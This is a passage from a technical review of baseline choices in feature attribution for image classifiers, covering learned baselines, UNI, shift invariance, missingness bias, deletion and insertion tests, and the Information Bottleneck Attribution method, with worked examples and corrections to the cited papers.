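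In one of their examples, with the constant factor set to 1, the function is f(p, q) = (p − 2)(q − 3) and the input is (3, 4), which gives an output of 1. The output is 0 whenever p = 2 or q = 3, so the inputs with zero output form two crossing lines. With the baseline (2, 3), where the lines cross, the only nonzero effect is the interaction between p and q, and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). The baseline (2, 1) also has an output of 0, but it produces two effects, −2 for p alone and 3 for the interaction, and the Shapley values are (−0.5, 1.5). A baseline with m wrong values can turn a single interaction into as many as 2^m effects, most of them for smaller groups of variables.

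The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features, so Ren and colleagues reduce the computation by penalising the change in output when one feature joins a small group, since wrong baseline values tend to show up there. Their program can learn one baseline for all inputs or a separate one for each.

On 100 artificial functions whose correct baseline values were all 0 or 1, the method learned 98% to 99% of the values correctly, whether the search started from 0, 0.5 or 1. On a second set of functions, it learned 87% to 92% correctly. A value counted as correct if it was less than 0.5 from the true one. This is a lenient standard, but the agreement between starting points shows that the method does not simply return its starting value. On real data, searches that started from zeros and from averages also converged to similar baselines, except in a few dimensions with several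 local minima.

This stability has a drawback, because the criterion does not require neutrality. In a linear model with baseline b, feature i changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) whichever group it joins. The penalty over the whole dataset is smallest when bᵢ is the median of the feature. If both features in the linear example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learned baseline is (0.5, 0.5), and the model gives it a probability of 62%. A baseline learned for one input alone would be the input itself, and all attributions would be zero. Ren and colleagues report errors on functions without strong interactions, which fits this result. The method works best on models that combine features much as an AND gate does.

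Another experiment by Ren and colleagues shows how much of an image a learned baseline can contain. They started the search from adversarial examples and measured the distance between the result and the original image. For one network on MNIST, the distance fell from 2.33 to 0.43. For a network on small colour photographs, it fell only from 1.19 to 1.11. They count this as success because the method removed part of the attack. But a baseline so close to a picture of a digit presumably still shows the digit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it represents the absence of every pixel.

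### Unlearning the input

Choi and colleagues look for a baseline close to the input on purpose. Their method, UNI, first makes the model worse at classifying the image in question. It takes one step in the direction that most increases the loss on that image:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \rVert}$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, 𝓛 for the loss and η for the size of the step. The program then searches for a small change δ to the image such that the original model responds to x + δ as the altered model responds to x. It measures the mismatch between the two outputs with the KL divergence and takes ten steps, rescaling δ to a length of 0.25 after each one. The baseline is x + δ, and the attributions are ordinary IG from there.

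The target in this search is the altered model's output, which should be less confident than the original model's but need not be uniform. More than one input can reach this target. In an example with three bell-shaped functions of a single feature, Choi and colleagues find four points where the original model reaches the target probability. The limit on distance leaves the two nearest points, and the program selects one of them by matching the outputs of all three functions instead of only their combined probability.

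They argue for a nearby baseline because a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and its effective weights change at the borders. A long path from a black image crosses many regions, so IG includes gradients from regions that have little to do with the photograph. A short path mostly uses the weights that apply to the photograph. They also object that black, blurred and noisy baselines each add an outside assumption, for example that dark pixels do not matter.

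The length of δ, the size of η and the use of Euclidean distance are all outside assumptions in UNI, although Choi and colleagues claim that it removes every such assumption and leaves only the model's own bias. The length of δ has a large effect. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 0.25 amounts to about 0.0006 per colour value, a sixth of one brightness level. Choi and colleagues write that the baseline can erase or hide important features, but as their algorithm is printed, it can erase them only for the model, because the picture hardly changes. The baseline is an adversarial example that contains nearly all the information in the input.

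The short path can also bring back the problem that IG was meant to solve. The one-feature network whose output levels off at 1 still outputs 1 for a baseline within 0.25 of x = 2, so the attribution is again 0.

UNI still does well in tests on six ImageNet networks. It differs from ordinary IG mainly in the baseline, so the comparison between them helps show the baseline's effect.

| Test (higher is better) | UNI | IG |
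|---|---|---|
| Rise in confidence along the path (rank correlation) | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.88 |
| Match between attributions and the effect of replacing random pixels | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Confidence as the top-ranked pixels return to an empty image | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.21 to 0.38 |

The first test favours UNI by design, because over such a short distance the output is almost a straight line and has little chance to fall. Both methods score low on the second test. On the third, UNI has a large advantage on every network, and this is the best evidence that a baseline full of information can rank pixels well. UNI's attributions also changed less under adversarial attacks, but the published scores for two of the six networks, ResNet-18 and a Swin transformer, are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

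### The shift test

An explanation should not depend on how a programmer encodes the pixels. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, test this by adding a constant shift to the input data, a common preprocessing step. The model can compensate in its first layer, so its predictions stay the same, but many attribution methods give different explanations. Kindermans and colleagues propose that a method should be sensitive to a transformation of the input only if the model is, a requirement they call input invariance.

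Tan repeated the test with IG, using a uniform shift of 0.5 at every pixel and a cross-shaped shift that affected only some pixels. With the uniform shift, a black baseline passed because he defines black as the lowest value in the input, which shifts with the data. A baseline of zeros failed because it stayed fixed, but passed once he shifted it too. With the cross-shaped shift, the explanation changed even when he shifted the baseline. He concludes that only uniform shifts preserve explanations, and that a non-uniform shift creates an entirely new model.

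The algebra contradicts this conclusion. Let s be any shift, with a separate value for each pixel, and let the new model be f'(x) = f(x − s). For the input x + s and the baseline x' + s, IG gives

$$\bigl[(x_i + s_i) - (x'_i + s_i)\bigr]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The shifts in the brackets cancel, leaving the original attribution. The calculation does not require the values of s to be equal.

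Tan's argument relies on a curve of the model's entropy for images with the same value v at every pixel. A uniform shift moves the curve sideways, while the cross-shaped shift distorts it. But after the cross-shaped shift, the new model's curve shows the old model's entropy for images of value v with a cross subtracted. This is a different slice through the same function, so its shape does not show whether the functions differ.

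His experimental result may be due to the type of layer in his network. A fully connected layer can compensate for any shift, because W(x − s) + b equals Wx plus a new bias, b − Ws. A convolutional layer normally has one bias per filter for the whole image, and a single number cannot cancel a shift that varies from place to place. If his network was convolutional, the cross-shaped shift changed the model, and the requirement f'(x) = f(x − s) did not hold.

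The shift test separates the rules for choosing a neutral input. Suppose x₂ rises by 0.5 in the linear example, so that the logit becomes 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and the input becomes (1, 1.5). The neutral baseline with one value for both features is now (0.5, 0.5), and the attributions change from (1.33, 0.67) to (1, 1). The neutral point nearest to the input and the one nearest to the data average both move with the data, so their attributions stay the same. The single-value version of Tan's baseline therefore fails the test for non-uniform shifts, because pixels with equal values before such a shift have unequal values after it. The set of neutral inputs passes for any shift.

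UNI should fail the test slightly, even with a uniform shift. The step that alters the model depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights, and that gradient is proportional to the pixel values. Adding a constant to the pixels therefore changes the step, which changes the target output.

### Units and colour scales

A change of units multiplies the features instead of shifting them. IG's attributions stay the same if the baseline is converted too, because each feature's difference from the baseline is multiplied by the same factor that divides its slope. A forum post, *Interpretability*, sketches a proof that IG is uniquely consistent under coordinate transformations.

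The rules for choosing a baseline are less robust. If we measure x₁ in the linear example in units half as large, its value doubles and its weight falls from 2 to 1. The model is the same, but the neutral point nearest to the input is now (1, 0), which is (0.5, 0) in the old units, and the attributions change from (1.6, 0.4) to (1, 1). Programmers routinely rescale features before training, so any rule that relies on distance, including the limit on the length of δ in UNI, will depend on how they did it.

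The entropy of a continuous input depends on the scale too, as it does for predicted house prices. For a continuous variable X with density p, the entropy is

$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)\,dx$$

and multiplying X by a constant a adds log₂|a| to it. A pixel value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0 bits. On a scale from 0 to 255 the same pixel has 7.99 bits, and on a scale from 0 to 0.5 it has −1 bit. Counting discrete levels avoids negative values, but uniform noise then has 8 bits per pixel with 256 levels and 16 bits with 65,536.

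With a non-linear colour scale, the most random image depends on whether randomness is measured in stored pixel values or in emitted light. The light a screen emits is roughly proportional to the square of the stored value. If the stored values are uniform noise, half the pixels emit less than a quarter of the maximum light, compared with a quarter of the pixels if the light itself is uniform. Each kind of noise has the highest possible entropy on its own scale, so a user who wants the noise baseline with the most entropy must first choose a scale. The entropy of a classifier's output does not have this problem because the classes are discrete. KL divergence and mutual information avoid it even for continuous inputs because they depend on a ratio of densities, in which the change of scale cancels.

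## Can a baseline remove information without confusing the model?

Occlusion, Shapley values and deletion tests run the model on mixed images, in which baseline values fill some regions and the original pixels fill the rest. The filled regions should hold no evidence about the class, and the whole image should be familiar enough that the model processes it as it would a photograph. These aims conflict because a black square over a dog's face removes the face, but few photographs contain black squares, so the square itself may change the output. A realistic fill avoids this problem, but it matches its surroundings and can therefore restore evidence about the class.

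### Missingness bias

Removing a feature can change a model's output because the feature is absent or because of what replaced it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the second effect missingness bias. To compare this bias in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so for ResNet-50 they painted the patches black. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token, that includes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so for ViT-S they left out the tokens of the removed patches.

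ResNet-50 correctly labelled an intact photograph of a flatworm. Blacking out random patches changed its prediction to "crossword puzzle", blacking out the least salient patches changed it to "jigsaw puzzle", and blacking out the most salient patches changed it to "cliff dwelling". ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" without the random or least salient patches, and predicted "sea slug" without the most salient ones. ResNet-50 seems to have classified the mask, since a grid of black squares looks like a crossword.

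The same thing happened across the whole set of photographs. With half of each image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and the entropy of its predicted labels fell sharply. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so an accurate model's predictions should be spread evenly over them. This entropy is measured across many images, whereas Tan's baseline maximises the entropy of the output for one image. The two measures can differ greatly, because a perfect classifier would have high entropy across images even though its output for each image had almost none.

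ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first, so the loss of important evidence is not the main explanation. Once they had masked a quarter of the image, the model's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones in WordNet, a tree of concepts.

Other colours did not help much. The dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave similar results. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but also removed less information, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred photograph.

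Missingness bias can make an explanation no more useful than a random one. LIME is an attribution method that switches image regions on and off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for different colours agreed little more than random rankings would. Removing the regions ranked highest in ResNet-50's own explanations also changed its predictions no more often than removing those ranked highest for a second ResNet-50, for a transformer, or at random.

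### Leaving patches out

ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 on all these measures, but the two models differed in both architecture and method of removal. In an additional experiment, Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S too. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so much of its advantage comes from the architecture. Leaving out the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

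Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used one model and changed only the method of removal. The model, built around a vision transformer, sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in the order given by several attribution methods and recorded the average confidence over the whole test, so lower is better. They replaced the deleted patches with black or white, set at −10 and +10 standard deviations from the mean brightness, both outside the range of any test scan. They also tried the lowest brightness in each scan, and attention masking, which blocks the removed patches inside the transformer.

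| Removal | Random order | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (−10) | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White (+10) | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With extreme black patches, the test cannot distinguish good explanations from random ones. If the model gave every scan the same three probabilities, its average confidence over the three classes would be 1/3, whatever those probabilities were. The scores in the first row are barely above 1/3, which suggests that the first few patches made the output nearly constant.

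Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, but filling the removed regions with the lowest brightness separated the attribution methods almost as well. The gap between random order and the best method was 0.153 with this fill and 0.176 with attention masking. Dark patches are common in MRI scans, where most of the background is dark. The results come from only 116 test scans and a model with 57% accuracy, so small differences between methods mean little.

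Leaving out tokens does not solve the problem for integrated gradients (IG), because IG needs a continuous path from the baseline to the input and a token is either present or absent. Jain and colleagues could not use token dropping with a method that learns a mask by gradient descent for the same reason. The model's output may also not be neutral when every token is dropped. When only some are dropped, the remaining tokens keep their positions, so the model can still detect which patches are missing.

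### The bias as a divergence

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias with the KL divergence, using a definition from earlier work:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{masked}}(y) \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}(y)\bigr)$$

Here p_clean(y) is the share of intact inputs to which the model gives label y, and p_masked(y) is the share after random masking. Suppose a model labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour". If masking makes it label 90% of them "healthy", the bias is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. In one of their examples, a transformer changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of a scan, although the tumour was still visible.

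Masking can do harm even when the divergence is 0. If masking made the model swap all its "tumour" and "healthy" labels, the shares would still be half and half, and the measured bias would be 0. The measure detects a systematic preference for some classes but misses errors that cancel out.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting the model's output, without changing the model. They fit a linear function of the logits, Wz + b, so that the adjusted output for a masked input predicts the label the model gave the intact input. They report that this correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or changing its architecture. On two tabular medical datasets, the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a decision-tree method, made the bias worse.

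When masking removes every feature, the correction also brings an accurate model's prediction close to the class prior. All inputs become identical, so the model gives them the same logits and the correction can only give one constant prediction. The constant with the lowest log loss is the share of each label among the model's predictions on intact inputs, which is close to the class prior if the model is accurate. In principle, the correction makes even a black image neutral, but the attributions would then describe the corrected model, which can differ from the original. The image experiments did not test this case because their highest masking rate was 15/16.

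### Eleven baselines and two tests

*Back to the Baseline* extends the problem from single explanations to the tests that compare attribution methods. Picard and colleagues scored attribution methods for a ResNet50 and a vision transformer with eleven baselines, using more than 20,000 explanations in total. The baselines fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** uniform or normal
- **A single colour:** zero, a random colour, or the dataset's mean or median
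- **Values from the image:** its average colour, or its pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- **Altered frequencies:** the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies, or their positions (phases), in random order

They used deletion and insertion tests. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of baseline values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The score in both tests is the area under the logit curve. A good attribution has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

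Their proofs for a linear model, f(x) = Σwᵢxᵢ + b, show why the fill affects the ranking. A feature that the test replaces early stays replaced in all later steps, so the best order starts with the feature whose replacement lowers the output most. Replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The gradient multiplied by the input, occlusion with a zero baseline, and IG with a zero baseline all rank features by this quantity.

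In the second proof, the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. This noise averages 1/2, so adding it to feature i raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average, and the total is lowest when the test starts with the smallest weights. Picard and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the best order starts with the largest weights, which would make the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. Take F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 5. Adding noise to the first feature and then the second gives average outputs of 6.5 and 7.5, a total of 14. The reverse order gives 6 and 7.5, a total of 13.5. The plain gradient ranks the first feature higher, so following its ranking gives the worse order.

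The stated result would hold if the noise had a negative average, but every order would tie if the noise averaged zero. The main point still holds despite this error, because the best order depends on wᵢxᵢ when the fill is zero and only on wᵢ when the test adds noise. In the image experiments, however, noise replaces the pixels instead of being added to them. In a linear model, this lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − 1/2) on average, so the best method is IG with a mid-grey baseline.

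On ResNet50, the insertion rankings stayed fairly stable between baselines, unlike the deletion rankings. Picard and colleagues don't see this stability as an advantage of insertion. They found that about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images much closer to the training data. They conclude that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again.

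The share of the score is indirect evidence of this, because it does not show where two methods differ. Suppose one method restores the full logit after 10% of the steps and another after 20%. After that their curves are identical, so the whole difference in their insertion scores comes from images that are still 80% to 90% baseline. In deletion, a similar difference would come from images that are still 80% to 90% original. The differences between methods would therefore probably support the same conclusion.

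Other researchers had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to cancel out the effect of the baseline. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the baseline.

### Measuring removal and familiarity

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information and keep images familiar to the model. They measure familiarity by the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in the training data, using the model's internal features instead of pixels. They measure information removal by the average logit as the baseline replaces more of the image, and count a lower average as more removal. Among the existing baselines, those that removed more information also produced less familiar images.

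Low logits are a poor measure of missing information because only the differences between logits carry information about the class. Logits of (4, 4) give probabilities of 50% each, while logits of (−10, 0) make the second class almost certain. The second pair has the lower average, so this measure would count it as better removal.

Measuring only the logit of the original class does not solve this. When black patches make a network classify a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, the logit for "flatworm" probably falls. The measure would count this fall as removed information, although the patches have added false evidence for another class. Unfamiliar fills would score higher on removal because they confuse the model, so part of the observed trade-off may come from the measure itself. The divergence of the output from the class prior would be a better measure.

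Elsewhere in the paper, Picard and colleagues require an image made entirely of baseline values to produce nearly equal logits. Low logits also do not guarantee this.

### An image without features

Their own baseline is an image for which the last layer of the network receives only zeros. To find it, they start from the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, its strength, and a phase, its position. They fix the magnitudes at their average over the dataset, r, which gives the image a natural mix of coarse and fine detail, and search for the phases φ that make the features as small as possible:

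$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. The resulting images look very different across networks, which supports their view that no single image is empty for every model.

They report a better trade-off between removal and familiarity than existing baselines achieve. The search partly guarantees this result. When the features are zero, the logits reduce to the biases of the last layer, so the photograph no longer affects them. The distance to the nearest training image is then the length of the shortest training feature vector. A single training photograph with small features is therefore enough to make the baseline count as familiar, even if no photograph looks like it.

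A baseline with zero features is not necessarily neutral. If the last layer has weights W and biases b, its output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot 0 + b) = \mathrm{softmax}(b)$$

which need be neither uniform nor equal to the class prior. Suppose half of a set of photographs show a dog, and the last layer receives one feature, h, which is 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise. A logit of 10h − 5 gives dogs a probability of 99.3% and other photographs 0.7%, so the average prediction matches the prior of 50%. But a baseline with h = 0 also gets 0.7%, which diverges from the prior by 0.94 bits. For this model, having no features is strong evidence that there is no dog.

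The problem may be small for ImageNet, where every class is an object and no class represents an empty picture. It is also easy to check with one line of code that applies the softmax to the biases. However, the search can stop before the features reach zero, and Picard and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the best solution.

Even a perfect solution is uninformative only as a whole image. Deletion tests paste parts of it into photographs, and these mixtures need not have small features or be familiar to the model. The maximum entropy baseline has the same limitation in Tan's deletion test.

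### When inpainting restores the evidence

Inpainting is another way to keep an image familiar to the model. A generative model fills the gap with content that plausibly fits the visible part of the photograph. Picard and colleagues illustrate the risk with a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A correct attribution ranks the snow highest, so a deletion test removes it first. The inpainting model fills the gap with more snow, the score hardly changes, and the correct attribution looks wrong. If the test removes the dog instead, the inpainting model may replace it with snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

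In another of their examples, one attribution method selected scattered pixels and another selected a structured region. The inpainting model produced almost the same picture in both cases, so the two methods would get similar deletion scores despite their very different explanations.

The inpainting model's fill depends only on the visible pixels, the shape of the gap and random numbers, so it adds no information about the label for an ideal observer who already has these. If some snow is still visible, the observer already knows that the photograph shows snow. Inpainting is therefore suitable for asking what the model being explained would predict from the visible pixels, but not what it would predict if the snow were gone, which is what someone checking whether the model relies on snow wants to know.

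### When the shape of the gap gives the class away

Removing every relevant pixel value may still leave evidence about the class, because the positions of the removed pixels can be informative. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used mutual information to analyse this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They studied tests such as ROAR, in which researchers retrain the model without the pixels that the attribution ranked highest. If the new model remains accurate, researchers conclude that the attribution missed the important pixels.

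Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x' the image after a program has filled them in. Rong and colleagues derive

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class that a new model can use. On the right, the first term is the information the image gives about the class once the mask is known, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask. The third is the part of this information that the filled image does not reveal.

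They illustrate the leak with a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or right side of the image. Suppose both classes are equally common, and a good attribution removes exactly the object. If the fill is plain grey on an otherwise varied background, the grey area reveals the mask. The terms then sum to 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a new model can classify every image by the position of the grey area, so the perfect attribution gets the worst possible score on the test. If the fill hid the mask completely, the terms would sum to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the new model could only guess.

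In practice, masks can leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images into ten classes from masks alone, without pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from IG averaged over noisy copies of the image, compared with 85% for complete photographs. Fano's inequality gives the least information needed for a given accuracy. It implies that the masks carry at least about 2.0 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class with certainty, and that complete photographs carry at least 2.2 bits.

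To hide the mask, they fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The weights add to 1. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their equations depend on each other, so a program solves them together. The program then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by the exact average. This method is called noisy linear imputation. A small network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no errors when the fill was a fixed colour, and many more with noisy linear imputation.

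Rong and colleagues tested whether the new fill makes evaluations more consistent. They ranked eight attribution methods by how accuracy changed as pixels were removed. Accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of rankings, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none.

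| Comparison | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a fixed colour, the same attribution method could come last in one order and first in the other. With the new fill, the rankings mostly agreed, and retraining made little difference. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from 4,686 seconds to 33.

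Tests that agree can still be wrong, because the new fill may cause a different leak. Rong and colleagues chose to average neighbouring pixels because they are so similar. In CIFAR-10, direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.89, so one neighbour alone explains about 79% of the variance in a pixel's brightness. When a test removes scattered pixels, this simple kind of inpainting hides the mask by restoring much of the information that was removed.

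*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids this trade-off by choosing the mask without using the image, its label or the attribution. The mask is then independent of the class, so I(C; M) = 0, and a fixed colour can reveal the mask's shape without revealing the class. The fill can still look strange to the model, so the model also has to be trained on images masked the same way. Because the mask no longer depends on the attribution, the test has to compare the attribution scores of the removed patches with the effects of removing them.

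## Can noise replace the baseline, with the information measured in bits?

Noise can replace a feature gradually, whereas a grey patch, an inpainted patch or an average of neighbouring pixels replaces it completely. Information theory gives the number of bits that remain at each stage. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz et al., 2020) uses this idea in Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which adds as much noise inside the network as it can while preserving the prediction, then scores each location by the information that still gets through. IBA needs no baseline image, but the noise has to come from some distribution, which takes over the baseline's role.

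### Mixing a feature with noise

IBA works on the activations R of one hidden layer. For each feature, a program first estimates the mean μ and variance σ² over many images. It then replaces the feature with a mixture of signal and noise:

$$Z = aR + (1 - a)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

At a = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at a = 0 the next layer receives only noise. Schulz and colleagues weaken the signal as they add noise because the later layers were trained on activations of the usual size.

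The program chooses the weights a separately for each image by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

Here 𝓛_CE is the surprisal of the correct class under the network's prediction, 𝓛_I measures the information that gets through, and β is the weight on 𝓛_I. The network's parameters stay fixed. The search starts with a ≈ 0.993 everywhere and takes ten steps with ten draws of noise each, so one explanation requires 100 runs of the network. A location's score is its contribution to 𝓛_I, summed over the layer's channels, and the program enlarges the map of scores to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to 0.

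### Why the measure is an upper bound

Ideally, 𝓛_I would be the mutual information of R and Z. Computing that requires p(z), the distribution of Z over all images, which is intractable for a deep network. Schulz and colleagues use the noise distribution q(z) in its place. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits the mutual information into two terms:

$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z \mid r)}{p(z)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z \mid r)\,\|\,q(z))\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z)\,\|\,q(z))$$

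The first term on the right is 𝓛_I. The divergence subtracted from it is never negative, so 𝓛_I is at least as large as the mutual information. This holds for any q that is the same for every image, so treating the features as normal and independent can only make 𝓛_I too large.

For a single feature that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the divergence in nats (units of natural logarithms) is

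$$D = -\ln(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - a)^2 + a^2 r^2 - 1\bigr]$$

Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and its value in the current image is 14, so r = 2. At a = 0, Z is pure noise and D = 0. At a = 0.5, Z has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1, and D = 0.693 + 0.125 = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. The table gives D in bits for other cases.

| Value of the feature | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
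|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (r = 0) | 0 | 0.46 | 2.61 |
| 12 (r = 1) | 0 | 0.64 | 3.19 |
| 14 (r = 2) | 0 | 1.18 | 4.94 |

A feature with exactly its average value can still get a score above 0. At a = 0.5, the next layer receives a value that varies less around 10 than noise would, which is evidence that the feature is close to average. IG with an average baseline would give this feature a score of 0, just as IG with a black baseline gives a black pixel a score of 0.

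The example also shows how loose the bound is. If the feature is normally distributed over images, D averages 0.64 bits at a = 0.5, while the true mutual information is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. They differ because the mixture has only half the variance of the noise. Dependence between features widens the gap. If two channels are identical and each gets its own noise, the bound is 1.28 bits, but together they carry only ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits.

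### What zero bits guarantees

If a = 0 in every channel at a location, the later layers receive pure noise from it and the score is exactly 0. This holds for any distribution of the real activations, because the Gaussian and independence assumptions affect only the size of nonzero scores. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the network's prediction does not require information from that location.

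The conclusion holds only if the network still makes the same prediction after the noise is added. When β is 1000/k or more, where k is the number of features in the layer, the program discards all the information and the correct class gets a probability of 0. The scores are then close to 0 everywhere, even at locations the network needed.

A location can also influence the network without being necessary. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network might use the information from such a location when there is no noise. Suppose a network detects a dog on the left or on the right, and a photograph has one on each side. Noise can replace either dog without changing the output, so the solution with the fewest bits keeps one dog and gives the other 0 bits, although the network treats them alike. Chance differences in the search may determine which dog it keeps.

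The method does not ensure that the noise is neutral. If a network classified pure noise as "carpet", a photograph of a carpet would keep its label with every weight at 0, and the explanation would be that no part of the photograph was needed. Independent noise also lacks the correlations between neighbouring activations in a real image, so a layer full of noise may be as far outside the network's training distribution as an image full of black squares.

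The weights themselves can carry information about the label. Schulz and colleagues measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with the bottleneck in place. They also trained a second network, the readout network, to predict the weights from the image alone.

| β | Information per feature, weights fitted to each image | Accuracy, weights fitted to each image | Accuracy, weights from the readout network |
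|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 100% | 76.1% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 30.2% |

With weights fitted to each image, the network became far more accurate while receiving less information. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to the removal of negative evidence, meaning features that count against the correct class. But the fitting process can identify negative evidence only because the loss contains the correct label. The readout network has no access to the label at test time, and its weights hardly improved accuracy. The fitted weights therefore show what the network needs to give a chosen answer once contrary evidence is removed, which may differ from what led to its original prediction.

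The table also weakens the claim that bits give attributions an absolute scale. As β rises from 0.01/k to 10/k, the information falls by a factor of 32, but accuracy barely changes. A region's score in bits therefore depends mainly on the β the user chooses. The published scale also seems to contain an error. For the starting weights of 0.993, Schulz and colleagues report 2.500 per feature, but the formula gives an average of 5.000 nats, or 7.2 bits. A missing factor of two would explain the difference exactly and would not affect comparisons within the table.

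Finally, the guarantee applies to locations in a hidden layer, not to pixels. In a convolutional network, each location responds to a patch of pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap. A location can therefore score 0 even when the prediction depends on pixels in its patch, because neighbouring locations can pass on the information from those pixels.

### Early tests and the choice of layer

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on two ImageNet classifiers. In their deletion test, they replaced tiles of the image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. They also checked how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A higher score is better in both tests.

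| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IG | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

These deletion scores are for tiles of 8 × 8 pixels. With tiles of 14 × 14 pixels, Guided Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, was slightly ahead on ResNet-50. IBA's small lead in the deletion test means little, because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on that test and left the other methods at their recommended settings. IBA's lead in the box test is much larger, but that test assumes that the network relies on the object, so it would penalise a correct explanation of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow around them.

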